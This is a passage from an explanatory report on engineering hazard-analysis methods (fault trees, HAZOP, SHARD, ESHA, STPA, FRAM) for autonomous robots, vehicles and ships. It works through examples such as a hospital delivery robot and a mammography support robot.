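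To check the approach, Czarnecki and Kuwajima adjusted the model to match a real driving system and ran that system in a detailed simulator. The adjusted model predicted that up to 16 missed frames would be safe. They then simulated 23 to 27 consecutive misses, running each case 100 times. No run ended in a collision with 23 misses, but 17% did with 24 and all did with 27. The model was too cautious mainly because, in it, the car accelerates as hard as it can whenever it loses sight of the vehicle. These results support the method for one braking scenario and one system, but they left steering errors to future research.

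They also draw a tree in which the car can misjudge its own speed as well as miss the vehicle ahead. They tighten the limit on missed frames to allow for ordinary speed errors, so the tree covers small errors of both kinds occurring together. A separate branch covers large errors of both kinds occurring together. They leave this branch out of the calculation because the errors are independent in their system, so the probability of both is the product of two small probabilities, which is tiny.

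Dropping that branch does not understate the total, because the sum of the two single probabilities is never less than the probability that at least one error occurs. But it can hide how often both occur. Suppose each error has a probability of 1 in 10,000 per approach. If they are independent, they coincide once in 100 million approaches. But heavy rain can both hide the vehicle ahead and make the wheels slip, which distorts a speed reading taken from them. If half of the large speed errors came with a run of missed frames as a result, the two would coincide once in 20,000 approaches.

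### A robotaxi and its remote operator

Correa-Jullian, McCullough and colleagues (2022) at the University of California, Los Angeles, combined the forward and backward methods in *Safety Hazard Identification for Autonomous Driving Systems Fleet Operations*. They divided a generic robotaxi service into the vehicle, an operations centre whose staff supervise the fleet remotely, and a maintenance centre. They also divided the service's working day into phases and analysed the phase in which an empty car drives to its destination.

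The forward part of the analysis uses an event sequence diagram, a more flexible form of event tree. The initiating event is that the car is on its way. Yes-or-no questions follow, such as whether the car has left its ODD, whether it has a failure, whether it responds correctly by itself and, if not, whether a remote operator sends the right command. The diagram has five endings: the car completes the trip, drives itself to maintenance, stops safely and gets help, stops safely but is left stranded, or is at risk of a collision.

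Correa-Jullian and colleagues identified the car's response and the operator's command as the two critical steps. They then drew a fault tree whose top event is the operator failing to recognise that the car needs help or to plan a response. The tree has seven basic events, including lost connectivity, uninformative data from the car and human error. Some of these are dangerous only in combination. For example, a lost connection leads to the top event if the car's self-diagnosis also fails to detect it.

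The study lists the maintenance centre as wholly or partly responsible for three of the seven basic events, and as partly responsible for whether the car responds correctly by itself. One careless inspection could therefore leave a car that needs help and cannot call for it, although the diagram shows the car and the operator as successive barriers.

To keep the diagram simple, Correa-Jullian and colleagues assume only one disruptive event per trip, though they acknowledge that several can coincide. The diagram therefore leaves out cases such as a car developing a fault just as fog takes it outside its ODD. It also follows one car at a time, so it would not show a whole fleet requesting help at once, as happened in San Francisco's power cut. Correa-Jullian and colleagues give no probabilities and say that someone still needs to collect the data.

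### Events that never reach the tree

NASA states that a fault tree covers only the faults the analyst considers realistic. The robot's tree would have looked just as complete before anyone noticed the spray from the washing machine.

Defining basic events by their effects is a partial answer, because "nineteen or more missed frames" includes misses from every cause, known or not. Czarnecki and Kuwajima go further and argue that developers need not identify every triggering condition, since a detector may miss an object because of some feature of the scene that nobody can describe. They propose sorting driving conditions into groups and measuring the error rate in each. This works if the test data represent later use. It would reveal the effect of the spray if some recordings came from the corridor at six in the morning, but not the effect of a gown designed after the tests.

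Another approach is to look for places where the model's predictions are wrong. In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2023) use statistical tests and a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the probability of each event depends on others, to select scenes. Experts then examine those scenes for new triggering conditions, add them to the network and test it again. In the hospital, if the model predicts slow detection on 5% of trips, there should be about 50 cases in 1,000 early-morning trips. If the log showed 90, chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference, and someone should inspect the corridor, though finding the cause would still depend on experts recognising it.

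### Order, time and feedback

If the robot checks the floor only when it is about to speed up, the analyst can use a priority-AND gate to record that the dangerous order is higher speed first, then water. But the analyst can't calculate how much of the time this occurs from the two shares of 5% alone, because they don't show which condition began first. If wet floors and spells of higher speed last equally long, the higher speed came first for half of the time they overlap, but if wet floors last 30 minutes and spells of higher speed last five, it came first for only a twelfth of that time.

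Dynamic fault trees, which Ruijters and Stoelinga describe as the best-known extension of the method, can represent the order of events, spare parts and events that force others to occur. Analysts can calculate results by converting such a tree into a Markov model, which lists the states a system can be in and how quickly it moves between them. For the robot's speed and the wet floor, the model has five states: neither condition, either one alone, and both together in each of the two orders. These models can become very large. With ten conditions that are each present or absent, tracking the order in which they began raises the number of states from about a thousand to nearly ten million.

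Feedback is harder to represent because a standard fault tree cannot contain loops. Late deliveries make the hospital robot speed up, which could lead to more emergency stops and further delays. An analyst can unroll the loop by drawing "late at nine o'clock" and "late at ten o'clock" as separate events, but the tree soon becomes unwieldy. Correa-Jullian and colleagues acknowledge that event sequence diagrams and fault trees handle feedback and changing conditions poorly, but still find these methods useful for a first analysis. They planned to add STPA to their own study.

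In a standard tree, an additional event also can never make the system safer. That is reasonable for broken parts, but everyday events can remove a danger as well as create one. If a bed parked in the corridor has already stopped the robot, the wet floor and slow detection no longer matter. Some extended trees can represent this with a NOT gate. Ruijters and Stoelinga note that needing one often indicates a mistake in the model, but in a busy corridor the gate may be accurate.

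### Probabilities that nobody has measured

Manufacturers can test a thousand valves to find out how often they fail, but there is no equivalent test for a triggering condition such as low sun behind a parked van. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) concludes that developers need new kinds of statistics for these conditions. Existing crash records, weather data and road maintenance reports were collected for other purposes. The study also names the dependencies between conditions as a challenge. *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving* (2023) finds that existing methods lack a systematic way to identify and quantify the relevant factors in a scenario.

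A tree can still be useful without numbers. NASA considers what analysts learn from its structure to be as important as the probabilities. Without relying on the 5% figure, the hospital can see from the three cut sets that no single condition is enough for a collision at 2.2 m, and that preventing any two of the conditions would prevent all three combinations.

Analysts can also repeat the calculation with different values. Assuming the conditions are independent, the robot has about 1.2 collisions in a million trips if each condition holds on 2% of trips instead of 5%, and 28 if each holds on 10%. Doubling all three shares from 5% to 10% changes the estimate about as much as overlooking the washing machine does.

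Even if the analyst knew exactly how often each condition occurs, the possible collision rate would span a wide range without knowledge of how often the conditions coincide. If each occurs on exactly 5% of trips, they might never overlap, and the robot would have no collisions of this kind. At the other extreme, they might occur only in pairs, so two would be present on 7.5% of trips and the robot would have 75 collisions per million trips. A log of how often the conditions occur on the same trip would narrow that range, while measuring the three shares more precisely would hardly help.

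## Guidewords, environment surveys and decision tables

Analysts can log a condition or add it to a fault tree only after someone has thought of it. To rely less on luck, many safety teams work through a fixed list of prompts called guidewords. The best-known method of this kind is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which engineers first developed for chemical plants.

### One deviation at a time

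A HAZOP team takes a quantity that the design depends on, such as the flow through a pipe, and combines it with each guideword in turn. For flow, "no" might suggest a blocked pipe, "less" a leak and "reverse" a pump running backwards. The team skips combinations that make no sense, such as "reverse temperature". For the rest, it records each deviation's possible causes, its consequences and what could prevent harm. The standard list has eleven guidewords: no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse, other than, early, late, before and after.

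Other industries apply shorter lists to a system's functions. *Environmental Hazard Analysis* (Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2014) describes two. Aircraft engineers ask whether each function could fail to operate, operate when unwanted, or operate wrongly. Analysts using SHARD, a method for software from the University of York, ask whether a service could be missing, unwanted, early or late, or have the wrong value. They separate "coarse" errors, which produce an illegal value, from "subtle" ones, which produce a legal but incorrect value.

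A team working on the hospital robot would soon consider "less braking", "late detection" and "more speed". With a person 2.2 m ahead, the robot stops in time in all three cases, so the team would write "no collision" for each. Any two of these deviations together cause a collision, but the procedure has no step for combining them. The HAZOP guideword "as well as" refers to something extra in the same flow, such as an impurity in a liquid, rather than to a second deviation elsewhere.

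Analysts can catch more combinations by assessing each deviation in several contexts. Aircraft engineers assess each failure separately for take-off, cruise and landing, because the same failure can have different effects in each phase. In the same way, the hospital team could assess every deviation on a dry floor and on a wet one. The entry for late detection would then show a collision on the wet floor. However, the team would still miss the combination of slow detection and the higher speed unless it had also listed speed as a context.

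The team could also combine deviations with each other, but this takes much longer. Suppose the robot has five functions and the team applies all eleven guidewords to each, which gives 55 deviations. At ten minutes per deviation, the whole team would have to meet for about nine hours. Assessing every deviation in six contexts would take the team 55 hours, and assessing every pair of deviations, without any contexts, would take nearly 250.

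A quicker option is to record how much safety margin each deviation uses up. Late detection alone uses up three-quarters of the robot's one-metre margin, which an entry of "no collision" would not show. If eight of the 55 deviations lengthen the stopping distance, the team can examine the 28 pairs among them in less than five hours. The team would still miss pairs that interact in other ways, such as when one deviation disables the remedy for another.

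### Encounters outside the task

Guidewords direct a team's attention to whatever the team applies them to. Dogramadzi's team at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory found this in six sessions between April and June 2011, when it used SHARD to analyse a proposed robot waiter. The robot would take a customer's order, fetch the drink from a bar and deliver it.

The sessions produced useful requirements. For example, the team asked what would happen if the robot failed to pick up a drink properly. Its arm could hit the table, or a cup could slip and spill, so the team recommended proximity sensors on the arm and a gripper that would stop the cup from spinning.

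But the discussion kept drifting away from the guidewords. If the robot crosses the room too fast, the consequences depend on whether it hits a chair or a child. The guidewords helped the team find errors inside the robot but did not prompt anyone to ask what else might be in the café. The team discussed only the outside features that the robot needed for its job. Dogramadzi and colleagues warn that such a list can seem complete, which could mislead a manufacturer into thinking it has found every hazard.

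Dogramadzi and her co-authors call encounters outside the robot's job "non-mission interactions". The robot waiter's job doesn't involve guide dogs or holes in the floor, but the robot has to deal with both safely. Factories and driverless railways avoid most such encounters by keeping other things away from the machine or having people supervise it. A robot that works unsupervised in a public café has neither protection, and they suspect that non-mission tasks may make up most of its work.

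Their answer was Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis (ESHA), in which the guidewords describe the surroundings:

| Group | Guidewords | Examples from a care home |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental features | Areas, surfaces, terrain features, ambient conditions, anything else | Corridor, polished tiles, full-height mirror, artificial light |
| Obstacles and simple objects | Point-like, line-like, surface-like and solid objects; solid objects can be fixed, movable or moving | Noisy vacuum cleaner, carpet edge, spilt beads, trolley |
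| Agents | Automatic machines, autonomous systems, animals, people | Cleaning robot, guide dog, child playing with the robot |

The geometric categories reflect how objects might appear to a robot's sensors. Analysts list examples under each guideword, describe how the robot would normally interact with each one, and ask how that interaction could fail. They then record the consequences and possible safety measures. In the care home, for example, the robot might fail to notice a staircase, fall and hit someone. Suggested measures included a baby gate and a sensor pointed at the floor.

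### What the Bristol trials found

People outside the Bristol team first tried ESHA at a workshop in September 2011. A group of four analysed the robot waiter in under two hours and found many safety requirements, but they left one column of the worksheet empty and needed help from the method's developers to finish. Another group considered a robot that searches collapsed buildings and suggested ways to keep it from driving over an edge, ranging from terrain scanners to a long body with a heavy middle.

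One entry from the waiter workshop shows how the survey complements the earlier SHARD analysis. The group noted that the robot could slip on spilt liquid or broken glass and fall over. Slipping would also cause errors in a robot that estimates its position from the turning of its wheels. The SHARD sessions had already found that a weak grip could make the robot drop a drink. Joining the two entries gives a chain in which the robot drops a drink, slips on it and loses track of its own position. An analyst can find such chains by checking whether the consequence in one worksheet appears as an object in another.

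The most extensive trial was a master's project in 2012 on a robot that guides elderly people around a care home. The student brainstormed the list of features without visiting a care home and completed worksheets for only some of them. Dogramadzi and her co-authors consider this enough to show that the method is feasible but not enough for a commercial product. In the search-and-rescue study, nobody involved knew enough about rescue work to judge whether the hazards were right.

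ESHA also examines one item at a time. The care home list includes water on the floor, artificial light and people in wheelchairs, but a separate worksheet for each will not show what happens when all three are present. The table above contains 15 guidewords if the three kinds of solid object count separately, which makes 105 pairs. A team could find one troublesome example of each pair, such as sunlight on polished tiles, in a few days. That is much more manageable than pairing every item on the list, but it would leave most combinations unexamined.

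### The survey at sea

*A method to identify and rank objects and hazardous interactions* (Bolbot, Theotokatos and Wennersberg, 2022) adapts ESHA to a theoretical unmanned cargo ship, 75 m long, that delivers feed to fish farms off Norway. It divides objects into those on, below and above the water and those on shore, and turns these categories into questions for the ship's operator, such as which vessels the ship meets, how fast they travel and what signals they use.

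The interviews identified many things missing from the tracking data researchers often use to study ship traffic. Those data come from transponders, which small recreational boats do not have to carry and other ships can switch off. The data therefore leave out kayaks, water scooters, some military ships, floating timber, fishing nets and people in the water.

Bolbot and colleagues then scored each item from 1 to 5 for how often the ship meets it, and again for how bad the consequences could be. Each step on either scale represents roughly a tenfold increase, so adding the scores is like multiplying frequency by severity. Sailing boats, fishing boats and high-speed craft scored highest, at 9 out of 10, because the ship meets them often and a collision could capsize them. The total doesn't measure risk, since it reflects how often the ship meets a boat rather than how often it would hit one.

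Some answers described things that are harmless until something else changes. Power lines cross the route far above the ship, but a natural disaster could lower them. Floating rubbish does not damage a ship of this size, but it could hide a person in the water, and a flying plastic bag could cover a camera. Bolbot and colleagues see such unlikely cases as a by-product of broad questions, and think they are worth collecting when a technology is new.

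Their ranking suits these cases less well because it scores each item separately. Rubbish gets the lowest severity score, and a person in the water gets a total of only 5 because few people swim in cold Norwegian waters. Neither score measures how dangerous the two are together. Similarly, an analyst cannot work out the chance of meeting a sailing boat in fog from one score for boats and another for fog. The ship meets about eight sailing boats on a summer voyage and at most one on a winter voyage, so the chance depends on when the fog comes.

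### What is true, what the robot believes and what it does

An environment survey lists what a robot may meet, and the York guidance adds a systematic examination of how the robot will respond. In version 1.1, from July 2026, Hawkins and colleagues tell analysts to break each task into steps, from the event that starts it to its successful completion. Some steps are "understanding points", where the robot needs the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether an obstacle is in its path. Others are "decision points", where the robot chooses what to do. Analysts then use the operational domain model to identify what the robot could interact with at each step, including things unrelated to its task.

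For each decision, analysts list what could be true, what the system could believe and which options it has. The guidance illustrates this with part of a table for a robot following a planned path:

| Robot's choice | Object present, robot knows | Object present, robot does not know | No object, robot believes there is none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep path and speed | Collision | Collision | Safe |
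| Keep path, slow down | Less severe collision | Less severe collision | Not listed |
| Change path to keep a safe distance | Safe | Not possible | Not listed |
| Stop and wait | Possible obstruction | Possible obstruction | Not listed |

Two entries in the first row end in the same collision but call for different remedies. Engineers should look at the robot's sensors and perception software if it does not detect the object, and at how it makes decisions if it detects the object but carries on anyway. Stopping can also be hazardous, because the robot may block someone's way.

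The extract leaves out the case where the robot believes something is there but nothing is, like the car that stops at a roundabout for an imaginary cyclist. Stopping is sensible given that belief, so an analyst who only checked whether decisions matched beliefs would find nothing wrong.

A needless stop by the hospital robot could also lead to a collision from behind. Suppose the robot travels at 1.5 m/s with a porter pushing a bed 2 m behind it at the same speed. It mistakes a shadow for a person and brakes, stopping in 0.75 m. The porter takes a second to react, and the heavy bed slows at only 0.75 m/s², so the bed needs 3 m to stop. It hits the robot because the porter would have needed a gap of at least 2.25 m to avoid it. Stopping for a real person would cause the same collision, but stopping for a shadow endangers the porter and the patient without protecting anyone.

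The needless stop is harmful only because the bed is close behind, and the table has no column for that. Analysts can add more yes-or-no facts, but each one multiplies the number of rows by four, because the fact can be true or false and the robot can believe it to be either. With four choices and one fact, a complete table has 16 rows. Adding a column for whether someone is close behind makes 64, and adding another for whether the floor is wet makes 256.

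A table about one object can also rule out events that could happen. The guidance marks changing path as "not possible" if the robot has not detected the object, since it cannot then steer around it. But the robot could swerve to avoid a second object and hit the first. An analyst should therefore read "not possible" as applying only when nothing else is happening.

Hawkins and colleagues consider other conditions when they assess how severe an outcome could be. In one example, a robot detects an object and slows down, but its wheels slip on a wet floor and it hits the object faster than expected. In another, an insulin pump reduces a patient's dose without medical need. If the patient's blood sugar is spiking at the time, it could climb too high, which could be fatal if the patient has other health problems or no clinician notices. For the hospital robot, a wet floor can determine whether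 it hits anyone at all, as well as how severe the collision is, so analysts should include such conditions in the description of the environment from the start.

Finally, analysts write out the hazardous scenarios and validate them, for example by asking an independent expert to review them or by simulating the task. The guidance covers a single system's encounters with other machines, but it does not explicitly address the additional safety problems of several autonomous systems working together. Analysts using a table for one robot could approve "stop and wait" for every robot in a corridor without noticing that two of them might wait for each other indefinitely.

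### A catalogue from dashcams

Analysts can also start from public video recordings. *Systematizing the Unusual* (Czarnecki, 2026) combines these with guidewords to catalogue road hazards. Transport Canada funded the work, and the US road safety agency NHTSA hosts the paper.

Czarnecki began with an ontology, an organised vocabulary of the things in a domain and how they relate. His includes roads, vehicles, people, animals and weather. He then combined its entries with guidewords such as "unsecured", "malfunctioning" and "exploding". Even an unlikely-sounding pair such as "exploding" and "manhole" can describe a real hazard. New York's fire department sent crews to nearly 4,000 manhole explosions between 2009 and 2018. An explosion can throw the cover tens of metres into the air, leave an open hole and make nearby drivers brake or swerve. Smoke sometimes escapes for minutes beforehand, so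 a car could detect the danger and keep its distance.

Next, Czarnecki searched for videos and images of each hazard, mostly from the United States and Canada. While looking for one hazard, he often found others, which he added to the catalogue along with new guidewords and ontology entries. The catalogue now has 347 hazardous conditions, with 893 videos and 344 images. Only about 100 of the conditions came from the first pass with guidewords, even though OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 helped generate candidates. The other 70% or so came from the videos and images.

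That figure is useful evidence that a guideword exercise can miss a lot, but it does not measure how much. The number of conditions depends on how finely Czarnecki divided them, and he notes that the catalogue has many subclasses of foreign objects on the road. A team that listed "object on the road" in the first pass and later split it into ten kinds would appear to have missed most of them. A longer first pass might also have found more conditions.

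The recordings are especially useful for studying sequences because annotators mark when each condition starts and ends. In a video from Burlington, Ontario, a truck's tyre bursts at 11.01 seconds and raises a cloud of dust. The truck starts to lose control 0.2 seconds later and veers towards oncoming traffic. An emergency evasive manoeuvre begins 0.8 seconds after that, and at 13.41 seconds a vehicle hits a fixed object. The published extract lists eleven hazardous conditions within 3.6 seconds, several of them overlapping. An analyst could search these records for conditions that occur together, such as dust that hides a vehicle just as it loses control.

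The catalogue cannot show how often these combinations happen. People share striking videos, so car surfing is easy to find, while hardly anyone has filmed an earthquake from a bridge. A near-accident caused by a low sun and a parked van may never appear online because the driver noticed nothing. A single camera can also miss causes outside its view. Most of the videos show human drivers, so they reveal situations that an automated car must handle but not the mistakes that only automation would make. Czarnecki suggests using the catalogue before STPA, which examines how a system's own control actions could become unsafe.

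### How complete and how repeatable

ESHA's developers hoped that a logically complete set of categories would help manufacturers show that they had looked for every reasonably foreseeable hazard. The categories are complete in the sense that everything in a café is either part of the background or an object in it, but this does not help an analyst much in thinking of particular examples. The hospital gown that confuses the robot belongs under "people", yet an analyst can consider that guideword carefully without thinking of clothing.

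Harper and Caleb-Solly (2021) concede in *Towards an Ontological Framework for Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis of Autonomous Systems* that the original guidewords have not been objectively proven complete. They propose basing ESHA on a formal ontology whose categories cover everything without overlapping. They still expect gaps when analysts apply these abstract categories to real places. For example, an analyst can list every element of a road, such as junctions, bends and straight sections, but not every road these elements could form. The ontology would at least help analysts see where their list was incomplete.

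The practical evidence is thin. Seven years after the first ESHA paper, Harper and Caleb-Solly described all its applications as small or partial. Workshop feedback was generally positive, but most participants were robotics researchers and students, not safety practitioners. Their comments indicate that the method made them think about new issues, but not how many hazards they missed. Bolbot and colleagues compared their results with ship-tracking data. This is an easy test to pass because those data were never meant to include kayaks or timber.

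A better test would be to give the same robot to two teams that do not communicate. Suppose the first team finds 40 hazardous scenarios, the second finds 50, and 20 are on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's scenarios. If it found the same share of all the scenarios there are, the total is about 100:

estimated total = 40 × 50 ÷ 20 = 100

Together the teams have found 70, so about 30 remain. The overlap also indicates how repeatable the method is, and here the second team missed half of the first team's findings.

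This calculation assumes that the teams search independently and that every scenario is equally easy to find. Teams with the same training and guidewords tend to think of the same things. If that raised the overlap from 20 to 32, the estimated number of missed scenarios would fall from 30 to about 5, even though the teams would have found fewer scenarios between them. Czarnecki's guidewords and videos cannot serve as the two independent searches, because he used the guidewords to decide which videos to look for. For the hospital robot, including a cleaner in one of the teams would be more informative than repeating the exercise with two groups of engineers, because the cleaner knows when the washing machine runs and the engineers do not.

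## Control-based analysis: hazards without any failure

Guidewords describe deviations from normal operation, so they are less useful when everything is operating normally. In their handbook on System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe a rental company on the coast of Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When customers parked on ferries and switched off their engines, the movement of the ferries triggered the devices. The ferry system was at a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived to remove the disabled cars, although the devices, cars and ferries had all worked as designed.

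### Safety as a control problem

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed STPA from the premise that accidents can come from interactions between parts that all meet their specifications. Older methods usually divide a system into parts, study each one and combine the results. Leveson and Thomas argue that this works only if the parts behave the same way alone as they do together and no feedback links them. Systems with a lot of software often meet neither condition.

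Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. Something has to keep the system within limits, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. Accidents happen when that control is inadequate, whether or not a part has failed.

A Tupolev airliner's landing in Moscow in 2012 illustrates the idea. An interlock prevented the engines from reversing their thrust until switches detected weight on the wheels. The plane touched down softly and a little late in a crosswind, so the switches did not activate. The pilots expected reverse thrust and quickly applied high engine power, which accelerated the plane forwards into a highway embankment. A soft landing is normally welcome, and the interlock was meant to prevent accidents.

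Leveson and Thomas exaggerate the contrast between STPA and fault trees, which they describe as chains of failure events. NASA's handbook allows normal events in a tree, and Kramer and colleagues built trees that include fog, tunnels and slow cars. An analyst could draw the Moscow landing with an AND gate, but the fault tree procedure does not require the analyst to ask what the pilots believed the engines were doing, a question that STPA includes.

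### The four steps

Suppose the hospital introduces a traffic program that directs all its delivery robots. Analysts begin STPA by listing losses, which are outcomes that the people involved consider unacceptable. In this case, the losses are injury and delayed emergency treatment. The analysts then name the hazards, which are states of the system that its designers can control and never want. One hazard is a robot being too close to a person to stop in time, and another is a robot obstructing an emergency team. The analysts reverse each hazard to get a safety constraint, such as "robots must not obstruct emergency teams".

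The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram showing who or what can give commands, who or what receives them, and what feedback is returned. Every controller, human or software, has a process model, its representation of the situation. The traffic program can order a robot to clear the corridor by driving into the nearest side bay, and it receives the robot's position every five seconds. The robot's onboard software controls the wheels and can hold the robot still when its scanner detects someone in the way.

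In the third step, analysts look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. They consider four forms for each command:

| Form | Traffic program: "clear the corridor" | Onboard software: "hold still" |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | An emergency bed is coming and the robot is in its way | A person is in the robot's path |
| Given | The side bay is occupied | The robot is in the way of an emergency bed |
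| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The bed has already reached the robot | The robot is already too close to the person to stop |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The program cancels the order with the robot halfway into the bay | The software releases the robot while the person is still in its path |

As in the York guidance, the context leaves out what the controller believes. Analysts consider false beliefs in the fourth step, when they write loss scenarios that explain why a controller might give an unsafe command or why a safe command might have no effect.

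### Two reasonable commands that conflict

According to the table, failing to hold the robot is unsafe when a person is in its path, and holding it is unsafe when it obstructs an emergency bed. Both contexts can occur at once.

A team is rushing a patient along the corridor on a bed. To clear the corridor, the traffic program orders the robot, which is by the opposite wall, to cross into a side bay. A nurse has just stepped into the same bay to let the bed pass, so the onboard software holds the robot still to protect the nurse. The bed has to slow down to squeeze past the robot, even though the order to move and the stop were both correct.

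The consequences could be worse if the onboard software stores the order while it holds the robot. The team steers for the gap beside the stationary robot, and the nurse walks out of the bay to help. The bay is now free and the bed is still several metres away, so the software releases the robot. The robot then carries out the stored order and drives across the corridor in front of the bed.

More reliable parts would not prevent this. The designers could make orders expire after a few seconds, or have the robot report that the bay is occupied so that the traffic program can choose another. They would also have to consider how old the program's information is. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s covers 7.5 m between position reports, so the program could send it back towards the bed to reach a bay it has already passed.

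Leveson and Thomas describe a real accident in which a stored command killed a maintenance worker. He had set a mechanical interlock to keep a military aircraft's bomb bay door open while he was in its path. People in the cockpit commanded the door to close, but the interlock held it open. When the worker released the interlock several hours later, the stored command took effect and the door closed on him.

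### Outdated beliefs

The handbook lists many ways a controller's model of the system it controls could become wrong. Feedback may be missing, late or misleading, or the controller may assume that its last command took effect. Restarting a device can also cause errors, as with the collision-avoidance system TCAS, which starts up with values suited to an aircraft on the ground. Pilots can restart it in flight, when those values may be wrong.

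One scenario in the handbook involves two protective functions on a landing aircraft. An automatic controller applies the brakes after touchdown, and an anti-skid function pulses them if the wheels skid. During anti-skid operation, the measured wheel speed can briefly fall to zero. The controller may then register the aircraft as stopped and not brake. An analyst can find this interaction without assuming a sensor failure by starting with "brakes not applied during landing" and asking what aircraft state the controller would have to register for that to happen.

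The prompts also cover situations with several controllers. Two controllers can send conflicting commands to the same machine, or each can leave a task to the other. In the United States, pilots and airline operations centres share some decisions equally, and the handbook reports that confusion over who was deciding has led to accidents.

### What the analyst still has to imagine

The control structure shows commands and information, but Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that it does not usually show physical relationships such as proximity. The hospital's floor-washing machine sends the robot no commands, so it could easily be missing from the diagram. The handbook does list "unanticipated conditions in the sensor environment" as a possible cause of bad feedback. The spray on the camera would fit this category, but an analyst would still have to think of it.

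Leveson and Thomas also state that the four forms of unsafe control action are provably complete. This claim covers only the forms, so a team could consider all four and still not think of a nurse sheltering in the side bay.

They warn against listing causes one at a time, because analysts then overlook how several can combine. But they give no procedure for working through the combinations, and describe their guidance on scenarios as "almost surely incomplete".

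For conflicts like the one in the corridor, analysts could add a simple check: for each command, compare every context in which giving it is unsafe with every context in which withholding it is unsafe. If a context from each group can occur at the same time, the controller has no safe choice and the designers must change something else. With five contexts in each group, this takes 25 comparisons per command. The check would not reveal problems that involve two different commands, such as a stored order and a released hold.

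### Systems that reconfigure themselves

*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) applies STPA to systems that change their own behaviour while running. In such a system, one part does the job and another monitors and reconfigures it. The paper includes the monitoring part's decisions among the control actions, whereas earlier analyses mostly assumed that this part made its changes correctly.

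They also sorted adaptations by how much developers can establish beforehand. Some do not affect safety, and some are safe in all conditions. Others are safe only in certain conditions, so analysts must ask what happens if the system's information about those conditions is out of date. The system has to assess the rest while it is running.

They tried the method on their own simple water heater and on two published research systems:

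| System | Hazards | Unsafe control actions | Loss scenarios | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water heater | 1 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
| Wireless sensor network | 2 | 29 | 33 | 48 |
| Underwater vehicle | 3 | 45 | 60 | 50 |

In one scenario for the underwater vehicle, a sensor starts taking readings at a lower rate and correctly reports this. The software adapts by choosing a speed that is too high, because its model of how speed affects the sensors is inaccurate. The vehicle accelerates and records inaccurate data, which the lower reading rate alone would not necessarily have caused.

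Diemert and Weber wrote only one or two loss scenarios to illustrate each unsafe control action, because there are "combinatorially many" possible scenarios. The 45 unsafe control actions for the underwater vehicle form 990 pairs, so 60 scenarios could cover only a small part of the ways they might combine. The study shows that the method is usable, but Diemert and Weber did not test whether other analysts would get the same results or whether their version finds more than ordinary STPA.

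*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to safeguards around an advanced AI model inside a company and finds scenarios that combine technical, human and organisational factors. Mylius argues that AI companies' workshops and expert discussions could miss such causes, but did not run a workshop for comparison.

### A robot that supports patients

Some people cannot hold the positions needed for a breast X-ray, and staff cannot support them during the exposure because of the radiation. MammoBot is a prototype that supports these patients with two robotic arms. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) combines STPA with SHARD, the deviation method that the Bristol team used on its robot waiter, to analyse the robot's hazards.

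Working with radiographers, robotics engineers and a spinal injuries charity, they drew the examination as a sequence of steps. They applied SHARD's guidewords to every action and decision, and then used STPA to look for unsafe actions by the radiographer and the patient. Many of the hazards came from bad timing, premature actions or misreading the system's state. For example, a radiographer might accept the patient's posture before it was stable, or a patient might move before the arms had returned to a safe position.

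The team revised all 19 of its original requirements and added eight. One had required the robot to respond to the radiographer within a second. A fast response is desirable only if the patient is ready, so the robot now has to complete its safety checks first. The X-ray also stays locked until the posture is stable, the arms are still, the patient agrees and the radiographer confirms, all at the same time.

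Stefanakos and colleagues attributed 13 of the 27 new or revised requirements to SHARD alone, seven to STPA alone and seven to both. These numbers do not show which method is better, because the team limited STPA to human actions and did not repeat the technical faults it had already found with SHARD.

Only SHARD led to a requirement for a waiting period after each change of posture, so a deviation method can find timing hazards when nothing has broken. Only STPA led to requirements that the system show who is responsible for moving to the next step, and that patients confirm they have understood critical instructions. These requirements concern authority and beliefs, which STPA covers explicitly. The analysis used expert opinion and a model of the examination, so only tests with people can show whether the changes make the examination safer.

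### Ordinary variations that reinforce one another

The waiting period could itself cause problems. The patient has to keep still in a tiring position, and if every movement restarts the wait, a restless patient has to hold the position for longer. That makes her more tired and more likely to move again.

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which the Danish safety researcher Erik Hollnagel developed in the 2000s, is intended for effects like this. Analysts describe the activities that make up everyday work, such as "hold the position" and "check stability". For each activity, they record six things: what starts it, what it produces, what must be true beforehand, what resources it uses, what guides or limits it, and how time affects it. They also ask how each activity's results normally vary, for instance by being late or imprecise, and whether the activities that depend on those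 results will absorb or amplify the variation. The name comes from resonance in physics, where small pushes at the right moments build into a large swing.

A calculation shows how strong the effect could be for the patient. If she moves at random, λ times a second on average, and the system requires *T* seconds of stillness, the average wait is:

average wait = (e^(λ*T*) − 1)/λ

Suppose the system requires ten seconds of stillness. A patient who moves once every 20 seconds on average will wait about 13 seconds. If she moves every ten seconds, she will wait 17, and if tiredness makes her move every five seconds, she will wait 32. Requiring only five seconds of stillness would reduce the 32-second wait to about 9 seconds. Designers could also ignore very small movements, or let her rest after a failed attempt.

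An analyst using STPA could find this loop by asking why the X-ray command might come too late. STPA works back from an unsafe command, while FRAM begins with work that is going normally. FRAM also does not require one activity to command another. A FRAM analysis of the hospital could include "wash the corridor" as an activity that affects "deliver supplies" by leaving the floor wet, although the cleaners do not control the robot.

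But the analyst still has to choose the activities and describe what they produce. If nobody knows that washing also produces spray, the analyst will not discover it by using FRAM. The basic method is also qualitative. It can help the analyst notice the patient's growing restlessness, but the waiting times above come from a separate formula.

### The claim about unknown unknowns

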